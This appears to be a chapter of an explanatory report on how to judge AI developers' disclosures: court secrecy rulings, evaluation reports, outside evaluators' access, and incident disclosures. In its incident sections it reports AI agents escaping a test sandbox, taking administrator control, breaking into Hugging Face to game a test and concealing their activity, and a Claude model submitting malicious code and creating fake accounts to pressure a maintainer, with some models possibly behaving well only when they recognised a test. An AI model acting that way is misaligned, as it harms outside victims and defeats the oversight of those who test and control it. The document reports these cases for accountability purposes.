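Courts upheld secrecy for the names of Meta's partners and for OpenAI's communications with its lawyers about the deletion. In both cases the company identified a particular kind of information and a recognised interest in protecting it. xAI's broader claim against California's disclosure law failed at the first stage largely because it lacked that detail.

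Courts also limited access when they ordered disclosure. The plaintiffs searched OpenAI's training data in a secured room and received users' conversations with names removed and copying restricted. OpenAI's concerns about trade secrets and privacy justified keeping this material from the public, but not from the plaintiffs.

Most of the secrecy claims that failed were broader than the interest they were meant to protect. For example, Meta failed to hide bad publicity, its spending and the outlines of its deals, and OpenAI failed to have ordinary staff messages treated as legal advice.

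The table compares each company's earlier account with what later came out. It lists what the company has admitted, or what its own documents show, separately from court findings and allegations.

| Subject | What the developer said earlier | Admissions and internal documents | Court findings | Allegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's books | Named Books3 for LLaMA; "publicly available" sources for Llama 2 | An employee described LibGen as a dataset "we know to be pirated" | Meta's sealing request was meant to avoid bad publicity; training on these authors' books was fair use | Meta distributed pirated books while downloading them |
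| Anthropic's books | General descriptions of its data | It wanted to keep its book scanning quiet | It downloaded more than seven million pirated copies; scanning bought books was fair use | Settled before trial |
| OpenAI's books | "Internet-based books corpora" | It trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on LibGen books | No ruling yet on fair use | It changed the datasets' names to hide their source |
| OpenAI's deletion of Books1 and Books2 | "Due to their non-use" | Lawyers were involved in the decision | OpenAI did not waive privilege over its lawyers' advice | The datasets were still in use, and OpenAI wanted to cover up piracy |
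| OpenAI's ability to search its data | It had no efficient tools | None in public; key testimony is redacted | Its witness was unprepared, and its counsel impeded questioning | It had the tools and had already run searches |

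## Evaluations: late, partial and redacted results

Lawsuits have revealed much less about AI developers' tests than about their training data, so a reader checking a test report usually has only what developers and outside evaluators publish. A report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. The developer may publish it long after people start using the model, show only the best of many scores, hide its connection to the test, or skip a step it had promised to take.

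### Late reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. It had clearly tested the model's abilities, because it advertised that Gemini "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought the missing card broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a card about three weeks later, on 16 April. According to Fortune, it was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager".

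Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments. Gülen (2025) explains in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage, and kept some safety findings for a separate audit. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed report once the 2.5 models were generally available. A longer report came out in late June, three months after the release.

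Calling a model "experimental" is a poor reason to delay its evaluation results once the public can use it, because the label doesn't make the model less capable of harm. The label is also flexible. The April card called the model a "Preview", and an updated card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, later called the same version "Experimental (03-25)".

In August, after British lawmakers had accused Google of a breach of trust, the company told Fortune (2025) that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. Either Google had results it could have summarised when it released the model in March or, worse, it released the model before the testing was complete. Readers could tell which happened if model cards gave test dates.

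Developers seem to be reporting sooner in 2026. SB 53 now requires a transparency report by the day of release, and a public launch probably counts as a release whatever the developer calls it. OpenAI published a safety report with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February. *Scheming research*, from the safety lab Apollo Research, lists the lab's tests of GPT-5.6, including pre-release versions, under OpenAI's system card of 9 July. These are two examples from one company, and nobody appears to have counted how many developers meet the deadline.

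Outside reviews are slower. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports in May and November, about three months after each report. The November review assesses the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, so its findings were nearly four months old when published.

A reader can measure a delay by comparing when people could first use a model with when its first model card was published. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the date of the latest update for many of its cards. That date may be much later than first publication, so an archived copy of the web page is better evidence of when a card first appeared.

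### Choosing the best score

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, and found that the Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. In one month before Llama 4's release, Meta had 27 private versions on the site.

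Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each version gets 1,000 votes against opponents of its own strength. It should win half of them, but luck will typically move its win rate up or down by about 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 points on a rating scale like the Arena's. With ten versions, the best score will on average be about 17 points above the true rating, which is 1.54 times that 11-point error.

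| Equally good versions tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 9 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 27 | 22 points |

Another 1,000 votes on the winning version would, on average, halve the inflation. Luck doesn't carry over to the new votes, but the first 1,000 still count towards the rating.

Singh and colleagues estimated that testing ten versions produces a much larger gain, of about 100 points. Luck could produce a gain that large only if each version had about 30 votes, and with more votes, most of the gain must come from real differences between the versions. Choosing the best of ten different versions is ordinary product development, provided the developer releases that version.

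The operator, LMArena, made a similar argument in its 2025 reply. It called the simulation flawed for treating real differences in quality as luck. It also said it published a score only for the model a developer released, to stop developers from reporting just their best test result. This safeguard didn't work well for Llama 4. Meta's highly ranked entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the public could download only a different version.

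Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that they began investigating when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. But neither the count of 27 versions nor their finding about access to Arena data depends on the disputed simulation. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A high score can therefore mean that a developer has trained its model on a lot of Arena data.

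Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Until test operators do this, a reader can ask how many versions the developer tried and whether the published score belongs to the version on sale. In a safety test, a developer can make its model look safer by reporting only the version, or the way of asking, that produces the fewest failures. Developers could disclose the number of attempts without revealing anything about the models they rejected.

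### Undisclosed interests

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had created the test, and OpenAI had paid for it, but the public learned of the payment only around the time of the announcement (Fortune, 2025).

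According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch was still finalising that set when it published this account, after OpenAI had announced its FrontierMath score, so the safeguard can't have protected the original result.

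Under the contract, Epoch could not publicly name OpenAI without its permission. Epoch asked before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024 and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI thus decided when readers would learn of its interest, and for some weeks FrontierMath appeared to have no ties to the companies whose models it tested.

Epoch also didn't tell many of the mathematicians writing the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work, though its contract allowed it to. The Decoder cites a claim from the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that more than 60 contributors were unaware of OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied to the post that Epoch should have "negotiated harder" for the right to tell them.

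None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Besiroglu said that the company had agreed verbally not to, though outsiders can't check a verbal agreement. Keeping the problems secret protected the test, since a model could otherwise have memorised the answers, but hiding the sponsor didn't, because nobody could cheat by knowing who had paid. Concealing OpenAI's interest in advanced mathematics from rivals would be a weak reason for hiding the sponsor, because the company was about to advertise its score.

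It's worth finding out who paid for any test a developer cites, who owned the questions, who had the answers, and who could stop the tester from publishing. A sponsor with all four advantages could still have earned its score honestly, but a reader should want someone else to repeat the test on questions the sponsor hasn't seen.

### Departures from a published plan

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of ignoring its own safety framework. The group said the "high" rating required safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. California's SB 53 requires large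 developers to follow their frameworks.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In its view, the framework required the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

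OpenAI's defence also depends on whether the model lacked autonomy. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests and that its internal experts agreed. But it said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks without help.

The timing of the clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's case. A developer that finds its plan unclear can publish a revised version before it releases a model. OpenAI instead explained the wording in the same document that reported the model's results, so readers may suspect that it chose the interpretation after seeing the results. The drafters may have intended the narrower meaning all along, so the timing doesn't prove bad faith.

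California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the state doesn't appear to have announced any finding or penalty by early December 2026, so the complaint is still an allegation. A reader can make the same kind of check by saving the framework that applies on the day of release, copying out each promise that names a specific trigger or test, and looking for evidence that the developer kept it.

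### What outside evaluators may see and say

In September 2026, Anthropic promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. The agreements that followed differ considerably.

Anthropic gave METR the most access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* describes a team working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews for METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

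OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research and Transluce both study how AI models misbehave. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain how each group will work.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
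|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the November report | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
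| Delay | METR published a week after its work ended | OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Veto | None | None over a whole report, but OpenAI must confirm anything that rests only on conversations with staff | None over a whole report, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Right to explain what is missing | Yes | Yes, including any refusal by OpenAI to confirm a statement | Yes, including any refusal of access |

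The last two rows show how a developer can block a finding without vetoing a report. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor stopped working for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, such as a log. The rule guards against employees' mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true and damaging statement out of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's assurance that it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

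Transluce's restriction is more serious because a developer's internal models may be its most capable, and the public will learn nothing about them from this pilot. Transluce will, however, give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance, though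 Apollo can ask to talk to more people. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models could act against users or whether its safeguards would catch such behavior.

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic, but still useful. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish. Mowshowitz thinks this "seems a lot like" contract work. Counting all four groups as independent checks would therefore overstate how much the public will learn.

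#### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, which will cover its computing costs. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic, when announcing this arrangement, said pooled or government funding would be better.

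Evaluators can also have non-financial ties to developers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditors with ties like these would have to step aside.

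That comparison is fair, but METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, it wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR 2026). It objected, for example, that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that weren't detailed enough. METR will therefore publish an unwelcome judgment about an argument, but this case doesn't show what would happen if it wanted to publish something that could stop a product launch.

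### Reading a redacted report

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November report on the company. METR discloses the redactions at the top, provides a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and says that its descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. A reader should look for a statement like this first, because a report without one may be missing much of its evidence even if it has no visible gaps.

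Readers can also check how much of the conclusion the remaining evidence supports. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measure, based on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark score, gave a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

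These figures matter because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches it if overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

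The published range extends well below and well above two, so it can't settle this disagreement. The redacted evidence might not settle it either, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The missing evidence isn't necessarily worse for Anthropic than the published evidence. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and those conclusions would presumably have been more alarming if the redacted material had clearly shown a greater risk.

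The wording of claims about results near a threshold deserves particular suspicion. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the August report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic could have used that phrase without revealing the confidential figures.

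It also helps if the reviewer judges the redactions. METR (2025) read both the full and redacted versions of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage and found the redactions justified on balance. METR's judgment is much better evidence than the developer's own explanation, because METR could see the redacted text. The reader still has to check whether the reviewer saw everything. For its 2026 risk report on four companies, METR relied on information that the companies had supplied, so a fact they never shared with METR wouldn't appear among the redactions.

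### Results published against a developer's interest

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude in Anthropic's tests, which placed models in difficult simulated situations. Anthropic presents itself as the more careful company, so it had an obvious reason to omit this finding. That makes the finding more believable coming from Anthropic than it would be from OpenAI, although Anthropic may also have gained some credit for candour.

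METR's critical review in May 2026 is another example of criticism that was published even though Anthropic could have vetoed it. A favourable review means very little if the developer blocks reviews that disagree with it. One published criticism therefore makes the same reviewer's later praise more informative.

By rating GPT-5.3-Codex "high", OpenAI also published unwelcome news about its own model. The Midas Project based its complaint on that rating, and a developer that had rated the same model lower would have been harder to accuse. Readers who want honest ratings have good reason to credit OpenAI for this one, even if they think it broke its plan.

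## Incidents: who reported what, when and to whom

A company can describe an incident truthfully and still tell the victims last, or tell everyone months late. To check, a reader can list the dates when the event happened and when the company discovered it, told the victims, told the authorities, published its account and corrected that account. Long gaps need an explanation. Most of the dates come from the company, so it helps to find a second account from somebody with different interests.

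Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to try to do better on the test.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

| Step | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
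|---|---|---|
| Event | Agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July | Its agents began getting round restrictions in May |
| Discovery | Early in the week of 13 July | Saw warning signs from late May; linked its agents to the attack on 20 July |
| Notice to those affected | Warned all users on 16 July and promised to contact anyone affected | Told Hugging Face on 20 July |
| Notice to authorities | Told law enforcement by 16 July | Said in July that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities |
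| Publication | 16 July | 21 July, with a full report on 26 August |
| Corrections | OpenAI's report later added detail about what the agents took | Found more affected services by 31 July; described the main model differently in August |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a good example of an early notice. The company said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no tampering with public models. It said it didn't yet know which AI model was behind the attack or whether customer data was affected, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. Hugging Face had already fixed the vulnerability, so publishing the notice did little to help anyone repeat the attack. The word "limited" was vague, but OpenAI later reported that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories, among other things.

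OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence and found they were probably investigating the same attackers. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI has since contrasted the quick disclosure of the Hugging Face attack with its handling of a later case. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI says the attack went through a conventional security process and the public heard about it the next day. That is accurate counting from 20 July, but OpenAI gives several earlier dates in its technical report.

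- **Around 26 May, eight weeks before the announcement:** an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **27 June, 24 days before:** an alert led security staff to a test in which agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- **5 July, 16 days before:** staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests two days later.

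The attack hadn't happened yet on any of these dates, so OpenAI couldn't have told Hugging Face about it. They are evidence of poor oversight, not of hiding an attack from its victim, but they weaken any suggestion that the attack came without warning.

OpenAI published a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as the technical report. Its timeline of 16 events omits the alert of 27 June. Someone who read only this account would learn that a team had noticed something in May, but not that security staff had investigated in June and let the test continue. OpenAI linked to the full report, so it wasn't hiding the fact, but readers should check the full version of any incident report for dates missing from the summary. The shorter account is blunter about some early signals, which it says "should have" triggered an earlier response, where the technical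 report says "could have".

#### What changed between July and August

OpenAI revised its account in several ways. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported on 31 July that OpenAI had found more affected organisations and services than the company had first disclosed. This correction made the incident look worse, which is some evidence that OpenAI was investigating honestly.

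A change in how OpenAI described the main model is harder to interpret. In July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model." In August it called the second model an "internal-only research model", comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and never intended for release. The July phrase suggests that customers would soon use the model, and the August phrase is more reassuring. Both descriptions could be honest, since a model can be more capable than another of the same size and "pre-release" can loosely mean "unreleased". OpenAI didn't explain the change in its August summary.

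OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In July, it said the agents had gone looking for the answers to the test. By August, it had found that most of them already had the answers but believed these wouldn't be enough to pass. METR's August investigation similarly found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

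METR carried out that investigation with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, and the two groups published their own report. OpenAI also says that CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate its findings. CrowdStrike was one of the experts OpenAI retained to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often hire investigators this way after a breach because the work may then be legally privileged, though a US court ordered Capital One to hand over such a report after its 2019 breach. A report that the investigator has published is stronger evidence than a developer's statement that an investigator agreed with it.

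OpenAI made several admissions against its own interest. It said, for example, that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This admission supports the argument, which California has since made, that OpenAI was careless.

### An incident OpenAI did not announce

OpenAI's agents wrote to several websites, including a German wiki, and the public found out from an outside report. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and said nothing.

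OpenAI attributed its silence to how it classified incidents. In a statement quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, "largely as a research question". It published such findings in research papers and system cards. It had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because it affected both companies' security. The company conceded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing misalignment incidents.

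This plausibly explains how a large company could fail to tell anyone, but it doesn't justify the silence. A website's owner has just as much reason to know that agents are writing to it, whichever department handles the matter. The EU's code of practice has a similar gap. According to The Next Web, it sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category.

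When a developer says nothing about an event, it therefore helps to ask how the developer categorized it and whether it affected people outside the company. A system card may show that a model sometimes ignores its limits, but a particular victim may not learn from it that they were affected. After the wiki case came out, OpenAI said it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways.

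### Where the figure of 80 incidents came from

California says OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times. A timeline of the disclosures and legal steps helps establish who made this number public.

1. **August 2026:** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack.
2. **16 September:** OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that it was also introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, described these as the first reports under the company's new disclosure framework.
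3. **25 September:** OpenAI disclosed dozens of incidents involving third parties. More than 50 images from ChatGPT users had appeared online, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*.
4. **30 September:** Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information.
5. **16 October:** OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, noted that it had not discovered or disclosed them until months later.
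6. **16 November:** Bonta sued, and put the figure of more than 80 in the complaint.

The number came from both OpenAI's own review and legal pressure. OpenAI held the records needed to count the incidents and had disclosed dozens before the subpoena arrived, so the subpoena can't have started the review. But the public learned the total from the California Attorney General's Office, which writes in the introduction to its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI "recently admitted" the figure to it. The introduction doesn't specify whether OpenAI was answering the subpoena.

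OpenAI's September disclosures also can't be treated as entirely voluntary. The California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had announced its formal investigation the month before. By mid-September OpenAI had also had to answer for the wiki incident. It may have wanted to publish anyway, but it had good reason to expect that some of these events would come out regardless.

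#### What the number counts

The figure is imprecise. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that Bonta's office wrote "over 80 times" in the complaint and "at least 80" in its press release. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

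The complaint's introduction describes these incidents as losses of control during testing, which doesn't establish that OpenAI's agents hacked 80 organisations. Some of the incidents may have been serious intrusions, while in others an agent may have briefly reached a website it should have left alone.

Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public log lists 28 incidents. If the log and the complaint use the same definition, OpenAI had published about a third of the alleged total. The definitions may differ, because an event inside OpenAI's own systems could count as a loss of control without belonging in a log of incidents that affected outsiders. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing its definition and the number of incidents at each severity level, which would not help an attacker or identify a victim.

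### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's reply

Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its own safety framework, and pursued growth at the expense of safety. According to Focal News, the unnamed victims in the complaint include government bodies, a law enforcement agency, schools and small businesses. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on these allegations.

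Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the conduct. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 together, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A different way of counting could produce a much larger sum, but an order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI.

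California's most relevant allegation for judging secrecy is that OpenAI answered the subpoena with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Since OpenAI could give a total, it must have had some record of the incidents it counted. Security and victims' privacy are good reasons not to publish that record in full, but weaker reasons to keep it from a state investigator. OpenAI also had an obvious legal motive for caution, because Bonta could use its answers against it.

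Only California's side of this dispute is public in any detail. The state sued 47 days after serving the subpoena, and companies commonly spend weeks negotiating what they must hand over. In Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the company has engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and will continue to. He cites its technical report, the independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

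Pusateri has a point about being singled out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that the others hadn't necessarily avoided them. Bonta also drew on OpenAI's own publications, including a report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. Developers that see disclosures used this way have a reason to publish less. But other companies' problems don't answer the allegation that OpenAI withheld information from an investigator.

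California's account also needs checking. The state's lawyers write that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the company's own alert prompted the investigation, and the company then contacted Hugging Face. The state's version has some basis, because Hugging Face's public notice came first, but it leaves out OpenAI's alert.

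A separate group of 15 states, including Pennsylvania, Texas and Florida, wrote to OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says the states told the company to preserve its evidence, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show they were safe. The demand to preserve evidence may matter most in the long run, because nobody can use deleted logs to settle a dispute about what the company's agents did. The office also writes that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which is misleading because only a small number of OpenAI staff used it.

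### Whether SB 53 required a report

KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell California about the attack, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. This fairly summarizes most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident, but one part of the definition is broader.

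The attack doesn't appear to have injured anyone and fell far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe. It could therefore qualify only under the category for models that deceive their developers in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. That category exempts tests designed to elicit the deception. There are reasonable arguments for and against counting the attack.

- **For reporting:** OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside an isolated environment, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI and escape. According to Focal News, an investigation cited in the complaint found that the agents tried to conceal their activity. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" about loss of control.
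- **Against reporting:** the agents mostly got out by exploiting software flaws, which isn't necessarily deception. OpenAI had asked them to hack and had switched off safeguards, so their behaviour may say less about the risk from models in ordinary use.

OpenAI therefore had a reasonable argument that it owed California no report, but that conclusion is less certain than KQED's account implies. Bonta's choice of other laws is consistent with a gap in SB 53 but doesn't prove one. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work isn't finished.

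If the attack did qualify, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI "discovered" it. If that was 20 July, the 15-day deadline would be 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement. If the earlier compromise of OpenAI's own system also qualified, and OpenAI discovered it on 5 July, the deadline for that report would be 20 July. OpenAI could have filed a report confidentially, so the lack of a published one isn't evidence that it filed nothing.

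### The UK test of a Claude model

In another July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was evaluating the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute and Anthropic both published analyses in October.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The institute also replayed the scenario to test whether the model had misunderstood the situation. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. An innocent misunderstanding is therefore a poor explanation for the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said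 more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better only because they recognised the test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. This matters because customers would normally use the model with the safeguards on. These conditions also shift some responsibility to UK AISI, which suits Anthropic. But Anthropic didn't use them to excuse the model, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

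The two organisations had different reasons to be selective. The institute had let a dangerous test reach a real person's project, so it had an interest in reporting that no harm resulted, while Anthropic had an interest in blaming the setup. Their agreement that the model behaved badly is therefore fairly strong evidence that it did. The maintainer's own account would be the best check on the claim that no harm resulted. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the developer and the tester, so the outside evidence from Hugging Face and METR matters even more.

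### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission has been asking OpenAI and Anthropic about these events. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), an article in The Next Web, said in mid-October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. Opening an investigation wouldn't mean the Commission had found that either company broke the law.

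Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover tests like these. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's argument would be stronger for its internal research model than for GPT-5.6, which it was already selling. OpenAI would still have to address the fact that the agents reached real companies' systems. If the exemption does apply, OpenAI and Anthropic could truthfully say they had no duty to report under the Act, and victims would have to rely on the companies' own policies.

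### What insiders have revealed

Some incidents become public only because someone inside the company talks. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds its models.

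OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. According to the Times, they decided against a public announcement because the hacker hadn't stolen information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

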